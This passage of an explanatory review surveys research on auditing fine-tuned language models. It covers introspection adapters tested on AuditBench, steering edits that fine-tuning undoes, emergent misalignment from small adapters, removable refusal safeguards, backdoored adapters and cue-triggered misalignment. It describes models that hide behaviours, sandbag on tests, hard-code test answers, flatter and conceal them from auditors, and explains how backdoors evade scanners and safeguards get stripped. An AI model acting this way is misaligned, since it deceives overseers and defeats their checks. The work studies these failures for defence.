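W + Δᵢ + A

At each training step, several copies are asked questions such as "Are there unique behaviors you display only on specific prompts?" The correct answer for each copy is a description of its own behaviour. Training changes only A, which is the same for every copy, so A can't memorise one answer and has to produce a different description depending on Δᵢ.

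The second stage trains the adapter to give accurate reports rather than invented ones. Shenoy and colleagues set aside a tenth of the copies and have a judge model score the adapter's reports on them from 1 to 10. For a copy that underperforms on number theory, "I underperform on maths" would score about 7 and "I try to be helpful" about 3. They pair reports that score at least 7 with reports on the same copy that score at least 2 points lower, and train the adapter to prefer the better one. They also pair the true description with descriptions of unrelated behaviours.

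The adapter probably adds little knowledge of its own. In Qwen3 14B, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer did 69% as well as a rank-16 adapter in every layer, so the fine-tuned model seems to already contain the information about a learned behaviour. Similarly, most of the judgment behind refusals seems to be in the frozen weights rather than in a refusal adapter.

### Results on AuditBench

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built to compare auditing tools. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, subtle support for Russia's geopolitical interests, or hard-coding the answers to programming tests. The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents that describe it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

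An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates each model by chatting with it and using one other tool. It then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeds if any is right. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best tool that reads the model's internals.

The adapter's lead over the next-best tool may be smaller than this. Sheshadri and colleagues give a success rate of 58.0% for a tool that needs no access to the weights. A second model writes the openings of various texts, and the audited model continues them outside its usual chat format. If the two papers' figures are comparable, the adapter leads by about one point. With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time.

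Auditing tools that find real evidence don't always help. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often ignored a useful tool or failed to guess correctly from the evidence it found. False evidence was worse. When steered towards honesty, the models admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. The training method also affected how hard the models were to audit. For models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool in the original comparison beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

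### What the adapter misses and what it invents

Introspection adapters work better in larger models. On new behaviours of the same general kinds as those in training, accuracy rose from 37.7% in Qwen3 0.6B to 77.3% in Qwen3 14B. Without the adapter, models of every size described their behaviour correctly less than 10% of the time. Training on seven categories of behaviour instead of one raised the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, however, it raised accuracy only from 1.9% to about 10%, with no further gain after five categories. Auditors can therefore expect much more from an adapter if they can guess what kind of behaviour they are looking for.

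The reward-model sycophant was a harder case because it has 52 related behaviours that serve one aim, getting high scores from reward models. Over 100 questions, it reported 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without. Its answers never stated the aim, so an auditor would have had to infer it from a list of odd habits. Diff Mining found hints of about as many behaviours as the adapter did, and its "AI" tokens came closer to the common theme, but they were much vaguer than the sentences in the model's answers.

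Shenoy and colleagues also audited nine models that had been secretly trained to comply with encrypted harmful requests, which someone could do through a company's fine-tuning service. A second model condensed the adapter's reports into five guesses, and one of the guesses was right 57.8% of the time. The reports described the loss of refusals but never mentioned the encryption.

False positives are a serious problem. The adapter tends to produce reports of behaviours from its training even in models that have none of them, especially when auditors attach it to the original model. Two of the models sandbag, meaning that they deliberately do badly on tests. With the adapter, 33.0% of their answers included claims of some kind of sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of answers from similar models that don't sandbag.

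Suppose an auditor asks 1,000 models one question each, and 100 of them sandbag. At these rates, about 33 of the sandbaggers and 142 of the other 900 would report sandbagging, so fewer than one report in five would be true. Asking more questions would help only if a model's false reports were inconsistent. The details in the reports were also unreliable. The adapter often said that a model would answer questions on some subject incorrectly without a password, a pattern from the adapter's own training that these models didn't follow.

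An adapter-based auditor can also fail against someone who controls the model's weights, as Merrill and Medley (2026), in *Symmetry Defeats Auditing*, demonstrated.

### Alignment shifts that nobody implanted

In all of these tests, someone had deliberately trained the behaviour into the model. Developers are at least as likely to face a model, such as one for customer service, that has become less safe by accident. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied such side effects in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They tested 213 public fine-tunes of Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B, most with no apparent connection to safety, on 1,523 harmful prompts in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks. They then trained introspection adapters to report whether a model had become safer or riskier in each category, and by how much.

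They also designed a delta-aware version, which relies on these fine-tunes being separate adapters. Suppose the original weights in a layer output 7 and the fine-tune adds −3. An ordinary introspection adapter works from the layer's input and has no direct access to either number. The delta-aware version receives 7 and −3 separately, so it can distinguish the fine-tune's contribution from the original output.

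The table averages accuracy with a score that counts every label equally, across both base models. The probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations.

| Test | Always the commonest label | Probe | Introspection adapter | Delta-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | 39.5 | 48.5 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| Familiar models, new categories | 30.4 | 54.1 | 49.4 | 52.3 |
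| New models, new categories | 33.7 | 36.8 | 35.3 | 41.3 |

The last row is closest to a real audit, and the results there are weak. For Gemma, the delta-aware adapter judged the direction of the change correctly 51.9% of the time, while always giving the most common answer scored 51.0%. The probe was competitive throughout, but it can only choose a label. The adapters can also write reports, which were much better than what the fine-tuned models wrote when asked directly.

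In one control, Yoshida and colleagues gave the delta-aware adapter the sum of the two numbers (4 in the example) instead of each one, and its score for the five possible labels on new models and categories fell from 32.5 to 17.5. Keeping the fine-tune's contribution separate from the original model's made the change easier to report, at least in Qwen. Someone with both sets of weights could recover the same information from a merged model, but a separate adapter makes it available at every layer without extra work.

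### What about the frozen base model?

Most of these methods reveal little about values the original model already had. Subtracting one model from another cancels whatever they share, and a component's weights contain only what training put there. Yoshida and colleagues' labels have the same limit because they measure change from the base model. If a model's answers about fraud scored 4 out of 5 for harmfulness both before and after fine-tuning, the correct label would be "largely unchanged". The model could therefore still be dangerous even if an audit of the adapter were entirely accurate. An audit of one component would also miss any behaviour that had moved outside it.

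Introspection adapters might do better, because they can be used to question the whole model. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two behaviours from AuditBench. When they added a behaviour to the model after training the adapter, 22% to 26% of the model's answers described it. When the behaviour was in the model from the start, and so in every copy they used to train the adapter, only 8% to 10% did. Without the adapter, neither model's answers ever described its behaviour, so the adapter did reveal something about the underlying model. But these behaviours came from earlier fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show that an adapter could reveal a tendency that developed gradually during pretraining. The adapter's false positives are also worst on the original model.

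Auditors can choose an earlier model for the comparison. Minder and colleagues compared some of their fine-tuned chat models with the pretrained versions from before chat training, so the difference included everything the models had learned since. The agent still identified the narrow fine-tuning, whose traces were stronger than those of the chat training. To learn about the values that chat training instilled, an auditor would have to compare the chat model directly with the pretrained one, but this kind of broad training left little or no trace. The pretrained model's own tendencies are even harder to isolate, because the only earlier version is the random weights it started from, and subtracting those leaves the whole model to explain.

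## How can behaviour escape the part meant to hold it?

Auditing a component is useful only while that component controls the behaviour. Further training can end this control while leaving the component almost unchanged.

### Behaviour can return by another route

A steering vector normally acts while the model runs, but developers can also build some steering edits into the weights. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested whether such edits survive ordinary fine-tuning in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*. They made two separate edits to each of five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One shortened the model's answers, and the other made it refuse harmful requests less often.

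They then trained all the weights of the edited models in two ways. The supervised training used OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers in which about 0.1% of the answers are refusals. The reinforcement learning used different prompts and a reward model that gives harmful answers low scores.

Their first measure, behavioural preservation, is the share of the edit's effect that remains after fine-tuning:

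preservation = (R_original − R_tuned) / (R_original − R_edited)

R is the refusal rate for the refusal edit and the average answer length for the brevity edit. Llama 3.2 3B refused 97% of harmful requests originally, 8% after the refusal edit and 63% after supervised training, so the edit's preservation score is (97 − 63)/(97 − 8), or 0.38. A score of 1 means the edit's whole effect remains, and 0 means the model behaves as it did before the edit.

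The second measure, the vector recovery ratio, ignores behaviour and looks only at the weights. The brevity edit, for example, strengthens what certain matrices write along one direction d in the activations. If ‖dᵀW‖ is that strength in a matrix W, then:

recovery = (‖dᵀW_tuned‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

If the edit raises the strength from 10 to 15 and fine-tuning lowers it to 14.9, the ratio is (14.9 − 15)/(10 − 15) = 0.02, so fine-tuning has undone 2% of the edit.

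The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Original | Edited | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 |

On average, the refusal edit lost 69% of its effect under supervised training and 2% under reinforcement learning. But across both edits and both kinds of training, fine-tuning reversed only about 0.4% of the edit in the weights, and always less than 2%. The loss of effect and the reversal in the weights were not significantly correlated across the twenty runs.

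Fine-tuning changed the weights about 2.9 times as much along the edited direction as along random directions, but hardly any of that change moved them back towards their original values.

Later training can cancel an edit's effect without changing the edit itself. Suppose an answer's length in words is 100 − 10a + 10b, where a is the strength of the brevity direction and b depends on other weights. At first a is 2 and b is 0, so answers have 80 words. The edit raises a to 6, which shortens them to 40. Training on long answers then raises b to 4, which brings them back to 80. Someone who inspected only a would miss this change, because a is still 6.

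In these experiments, refusal returned, so the fine-tuned models were safer than the edited ones. If a developer uses an edit to suppress harmful behaviour, the return of that behaviour makes the model less safe. Misalignment returned in much the same way when Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept training a model whose misalignment features they had blocked.

Glass and colleagues conclude that an edit loses more of its effect when the training data works against it. The brevity edit fits this on average, keeping 73% of its effect under supervised training on OpenOrca, which has few examples that specifically reward long answers. But it lost all of its effect in SOLAR and most of it in Qwen3. Glass and colleagues also did not vary the share of refusals in the data, which would have tested the explanation directly.

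The reinforcement learning used a different dataset, a tenth of the learning rate, and fewer than half as many steps as the supervised training, so it may just have changed the models less. The difference between their results is therefore not evidence that reinforcement learning is gentler in general. Supervised training raised refusals in the unedited SOLAR model from 60% to 79%, so the edited model, at 62%, still refused less than it would have without the edit.

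Nobody has yet traced how the refusals came back. Glass and colleagues suspect that the original direction no longer controls them, so applying the same edit again would not work, but they did not test this. They advise testing the behaviour again after any further training. They also recommend that developers intervene while the model runs, where possible, instead of editing its parameters, because a new steering vector is easy to compute for the fine-tuned model.

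### A small adapter can learn the wrong lesson

An adapter's size also affects what it learns. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the flaws. They then asked the model general questions unrelated to code.

Models trained on insecure code with a rank-32 adapter gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for models fully fine-tuned on the same data. The rate for adapters trained on secure code was about 0.1%. Each figure combines four runs, and one of the four insecure-code adapters produced almost no misaligned answers.

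In single runs, misaligned answers fell as adapter rank increased, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. The model wrote more insecure code at the highest rank than at the lowest, so the larger adapter had learned the intended task better while misbehaving less elsewhere.

Drake and Eberstadt attribute this to capacity. Suppose that learning to write the insecure code directly takes changes in twenty directions, each of which lowers the training error by 1. Strengthening a malicious persona that the model already has takes one direction and lowers the error by 5, because a malicious character is somewhat more likely to write insecure code. A rank-1 adapter, which can change only one direction, lowers the error most by strengthening the persona. An update with room for all twenty directions can learn the code itself, which leaves little error for the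 persona to reduce.

Their measurements partly support this account. The adapters' weight changes lay along the persona direction 3.7 times as much as expected by chance, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. Pushing the original model's activations towards the persona also lowered its error on insecure code, and this effect had almost vanished after full fine-tuning. However, the same push lowered the error on secure code about 70% as much, so most of the effect may have little to do with malice.

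Rank is also hard to separate from the amount of training. The rank-64 adapters reached a lower training error than the rank-1 adapters, so Drake and Eberstadt attribute the trend to both factors together. But full fine-tuning ended with a higher error than the adapters and still produced almost no misalignment, so the amount of training can't explain the whole difference between full fine-tuning and the adapters.

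This result seems to conflict with Xue and Mirzasoleiman's finding that a rank-1 adapter was the best way to add refusals. Both can be true if refusing is simple enough to fit in one direction and writing insecure code isn't. The danger would then come from training an adapter to learn more than it can hold.

Full fine-tuning is not a general remedy. With bad medical advice as the training data, about 22% of answers were misaligned after full fine-tuning, compared with 25% to 28% after training with an adapter. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that this advice is already close to the persona, so even a large update ends up at that persona. They could barely measure this closeness directly. It also differs from how openly harmful the data looks, since advice about extreme sports was rated the most openly harmful of the four datasets they compared but led to only 6.4% misaligned answers.

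Steering the activations away from the persona during the medical fine-tuning was also meant to keep the model from adopting it. Instead, misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model, and from 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter version. Steering by the same amount in random directions did not raise the rate.

The arithmetic of preventative steering predicts this outcome. If fitting the training answers requires an activation of 5 along the persona direction and the steering adds −3, the weights have to add 8.

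Deleting the persona direction during training, on the other hand, helped with insecure code. Among coherent prose answers from the rank-32 adapter, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when Drake and Eberstadt deleted a random direction. They conclude that removing the direction works when the persona is a shortcut and can backfire when the data is openly harmful. But the successful experiment deleted a direction while training an adapter on code, and the unsuccessful one pushed against a direction during full fine-tuning on medical advice. Any of these differences could explain why only one worked. For instance, training can adjust the weights to offset a push of −3, but the weights can't use a direction that the training program deletes on every pass.

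Nearly all of this evidence comes from the Qwen2.5 family, and the effect of rank did not appear in every model in that family. In the 7 and 14 billion parameter versions, misalignment from insecure code stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. In Gemma 2 27B, an adapter trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.5% for one trained on secure code, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer working with another model would have to repeat the comparison, ideally at several ranks.

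### Safeguards that other people can remove

A detachable adapter is convenient for its developer, but it is a weakness when the adapter is what makes the model refuse. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that anyone who has a model's weights can easily switch off safety tools that sit outside the model, such as filters. A refusal adapter in a separate file is nearly as easy to switch off, since the user can run the model without it. Merging the adapter into the weights prevents this, but the user can still train the model further. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make undoing it require more resources.

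Developers also can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

It therefore matters whether the removable part holds the safeguard or the harm. Developers can collect a harmful behaviour in one component and delete that component before release, so users never receive it. But if the component holds the safeguard, users can remove it and still have a working model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can keep the safeguard attached, although it gives up some of that control if it lets customers fine-tune the model.

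Even deleting the harmful part may work less well for values than for knowledge. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering whole scientific subjects out of training data seems to give lasting protection against later tampering, but filtering meant to shape simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or refusal, does not. One likely reason is that restoring missing virology knowledge requires supplying many facts, whereas a model that already has the relevant knowledge needs only a little training to start complying.

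### Checking the assembled model

Adapters shared online can carry hidden behaviour. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that malicious adapters can spread quickly and are hard to recognise from their weights. They describe a scanner that was almost perfect on a benchmark of 13,300 adapters but caught none of the adapters from a later study. In their own tests, defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks on another.

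Backdoors are especially hard to detect for a site that hosts adapters. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* notes that such a site may have to judge many adapters before running any of them, without knowing the trigger, the hidden behaviour or which inputs would reveal it.

Merging an adapter into the model can make a backdoor even harder to detect. *LoRAScan* (2026) explains that merging can dilute the signs of a backdoor, and proposes monitoring the adapter while the model runs. The method selects about 5% of the places where the adapter attaches to the model and measures the few numbers that pass through the adapter's narrow middle at each one. It rejects any input that concentrates the activity in an unusual spike. Monitoring this selection worked substantially better than monitoring every place. The method requires the adapter to remain separate, which is a practical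 reason not to merge adapters from unknown sources.

Adapters that pass every check individually can also weaken a model's refusals when they are combined, so a provider has to test the assembled model in the form people will use.

The first requirement is to know which parts have gone into a model. *Audit Before You Merge* reports that public collections include adapters made for a different version of the base model and adapters that change almost nothing. Including these faulty adapters inflated the measured interference between adapters by about ten percentage points. Casper and colleagues add that openly shared models often pass through many hands, which makes it hard to establish who introduced a harmful behaviour. A record of where each part came from and which combinations it has been tested in would make a failure easier to trace.

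The tests also have to match the settings in use, including each adapter's strength. If users can switch on one or two of ten adapters, each at three possible strengths, there are 30 + 405 = 435 settings. Testing them all is feasible, but only if the software blocks any setting outside the tested list. The list should also include numerical precision. Glass and colleagues cite evidence that quantisation, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, can restore knowledge that a model had supposedly unlearned, and they suspect it could affect steering edits similarly.

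For each setting, testers need harmful requests on many subjects, including subjects that none of the adapters concerns, because relaxing refusals in one field can relax them in another. They also need harmless requests, to catch a model that has started refusing everything. Other safety functions need their own check, since the merged models in Choudhary and colleagues' experiment kept most of their refusals but could no longer rate harm. Running the same tests on the base model without adapters shows which failures the adapters introduced. Testers need to repeat the tests after any change to the base model, an adapter or its strength.

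### Misbehaviour behind a trigger

An assembled model can pass all of these tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for ordinary dishes without fish. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

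The same pattern appeared after several apparent fixes for emergent misalignment. Each row of the table starts with training on insecure code, and the cue is a prompt that resembles the training data, such as an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

| Apparent fix | Model | Misaligned, ordinary questions | Misaligned, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in 80% harmless conversations | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
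| The same mixture | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Training afterwards on 10,000 harmless conversations | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Presenting the code as teaching material | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

Training afterwards on harmless conversations came closest to repairing the model, although most of the little misalignment that remained appeared on two of the eight test questions. Presenting the code as teaching material left a clear trigger in GPT-4.1 but hardly any in GPT-4o.

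The result for teaching material bears on Drake and Eberstadt's most successful remedy, which was to present the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise that the user had requested. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to zero, but they measured this with ordinary questions. A developer who relied on the remedy would also need to test the model with questions framed as security exercises.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can reduce its training error either by changing its behaviour everywhere or by changing it only when certain features are present. If every insecure answer in the mixed data is code and every harmless answer is conversation, then a rule of misbehaving only around code fits all the examples. Adding more harmless conversation increases the training error of a model that misbehaves everywhere, but not of one that follows this rule.

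The cues that bring the behaviour back can be hard to foresee. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, together with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, 31% of replies to a question about the model's name included "Hitler". After inoculation, most of the trained models nearly always gave that answer when the prompt was present and almost never without it. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in a substantial share of replies. A second inoculation prompt worked much better, and only wording very close to it revived the persona.

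Some kinds of training data weaken the triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, again with an inoculation prompt. When they repeated that prompt after training, 21.6% of the model's answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Training on self-written answers did not help with Qwen3-32B.

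Including written reasoning in the training data reduced the rate in DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%. The paper interprets the reasoning as a longer form of inoculation, because it explains why a wrong answer is appropriate. But training on the same answers without the reasoning still reduced the rate to 6.3%, so most of the improvement must have come from something else about those answers, possibly their format.

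All of these experiments used small-scale supervised fine-tuning, but some evidence comes from a more realistic setting. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training after reward hacking removed misalignment on chat-like tests, while up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

Dubiński and colleagues doubt that anyone could guess the cues without knowing the misaligned training data, and testing every possible prompt isn't practical. Developers are better placed than outside auditors because they can build tests from their own data. After deleting a value component, they can test the model with prompts that share the subject, format and instructions of the component's training examples. An unmarked harmful example elsewhere in the data could still leave a trigger that these prompts miss.

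The parts of a model that respond to a trigger may also do ordinary work, so finding the trigger may not reveal a separate part to delete. Dubiński and colleagues cite a study of backdoors that make a model switch languages. The attention heads that responded to the trigger were largely the ones that normally represent the output language. That result is about language, not values, but if triggers for harmful behaviour work the same way, deleting the heads responsible would also damage their normal function.
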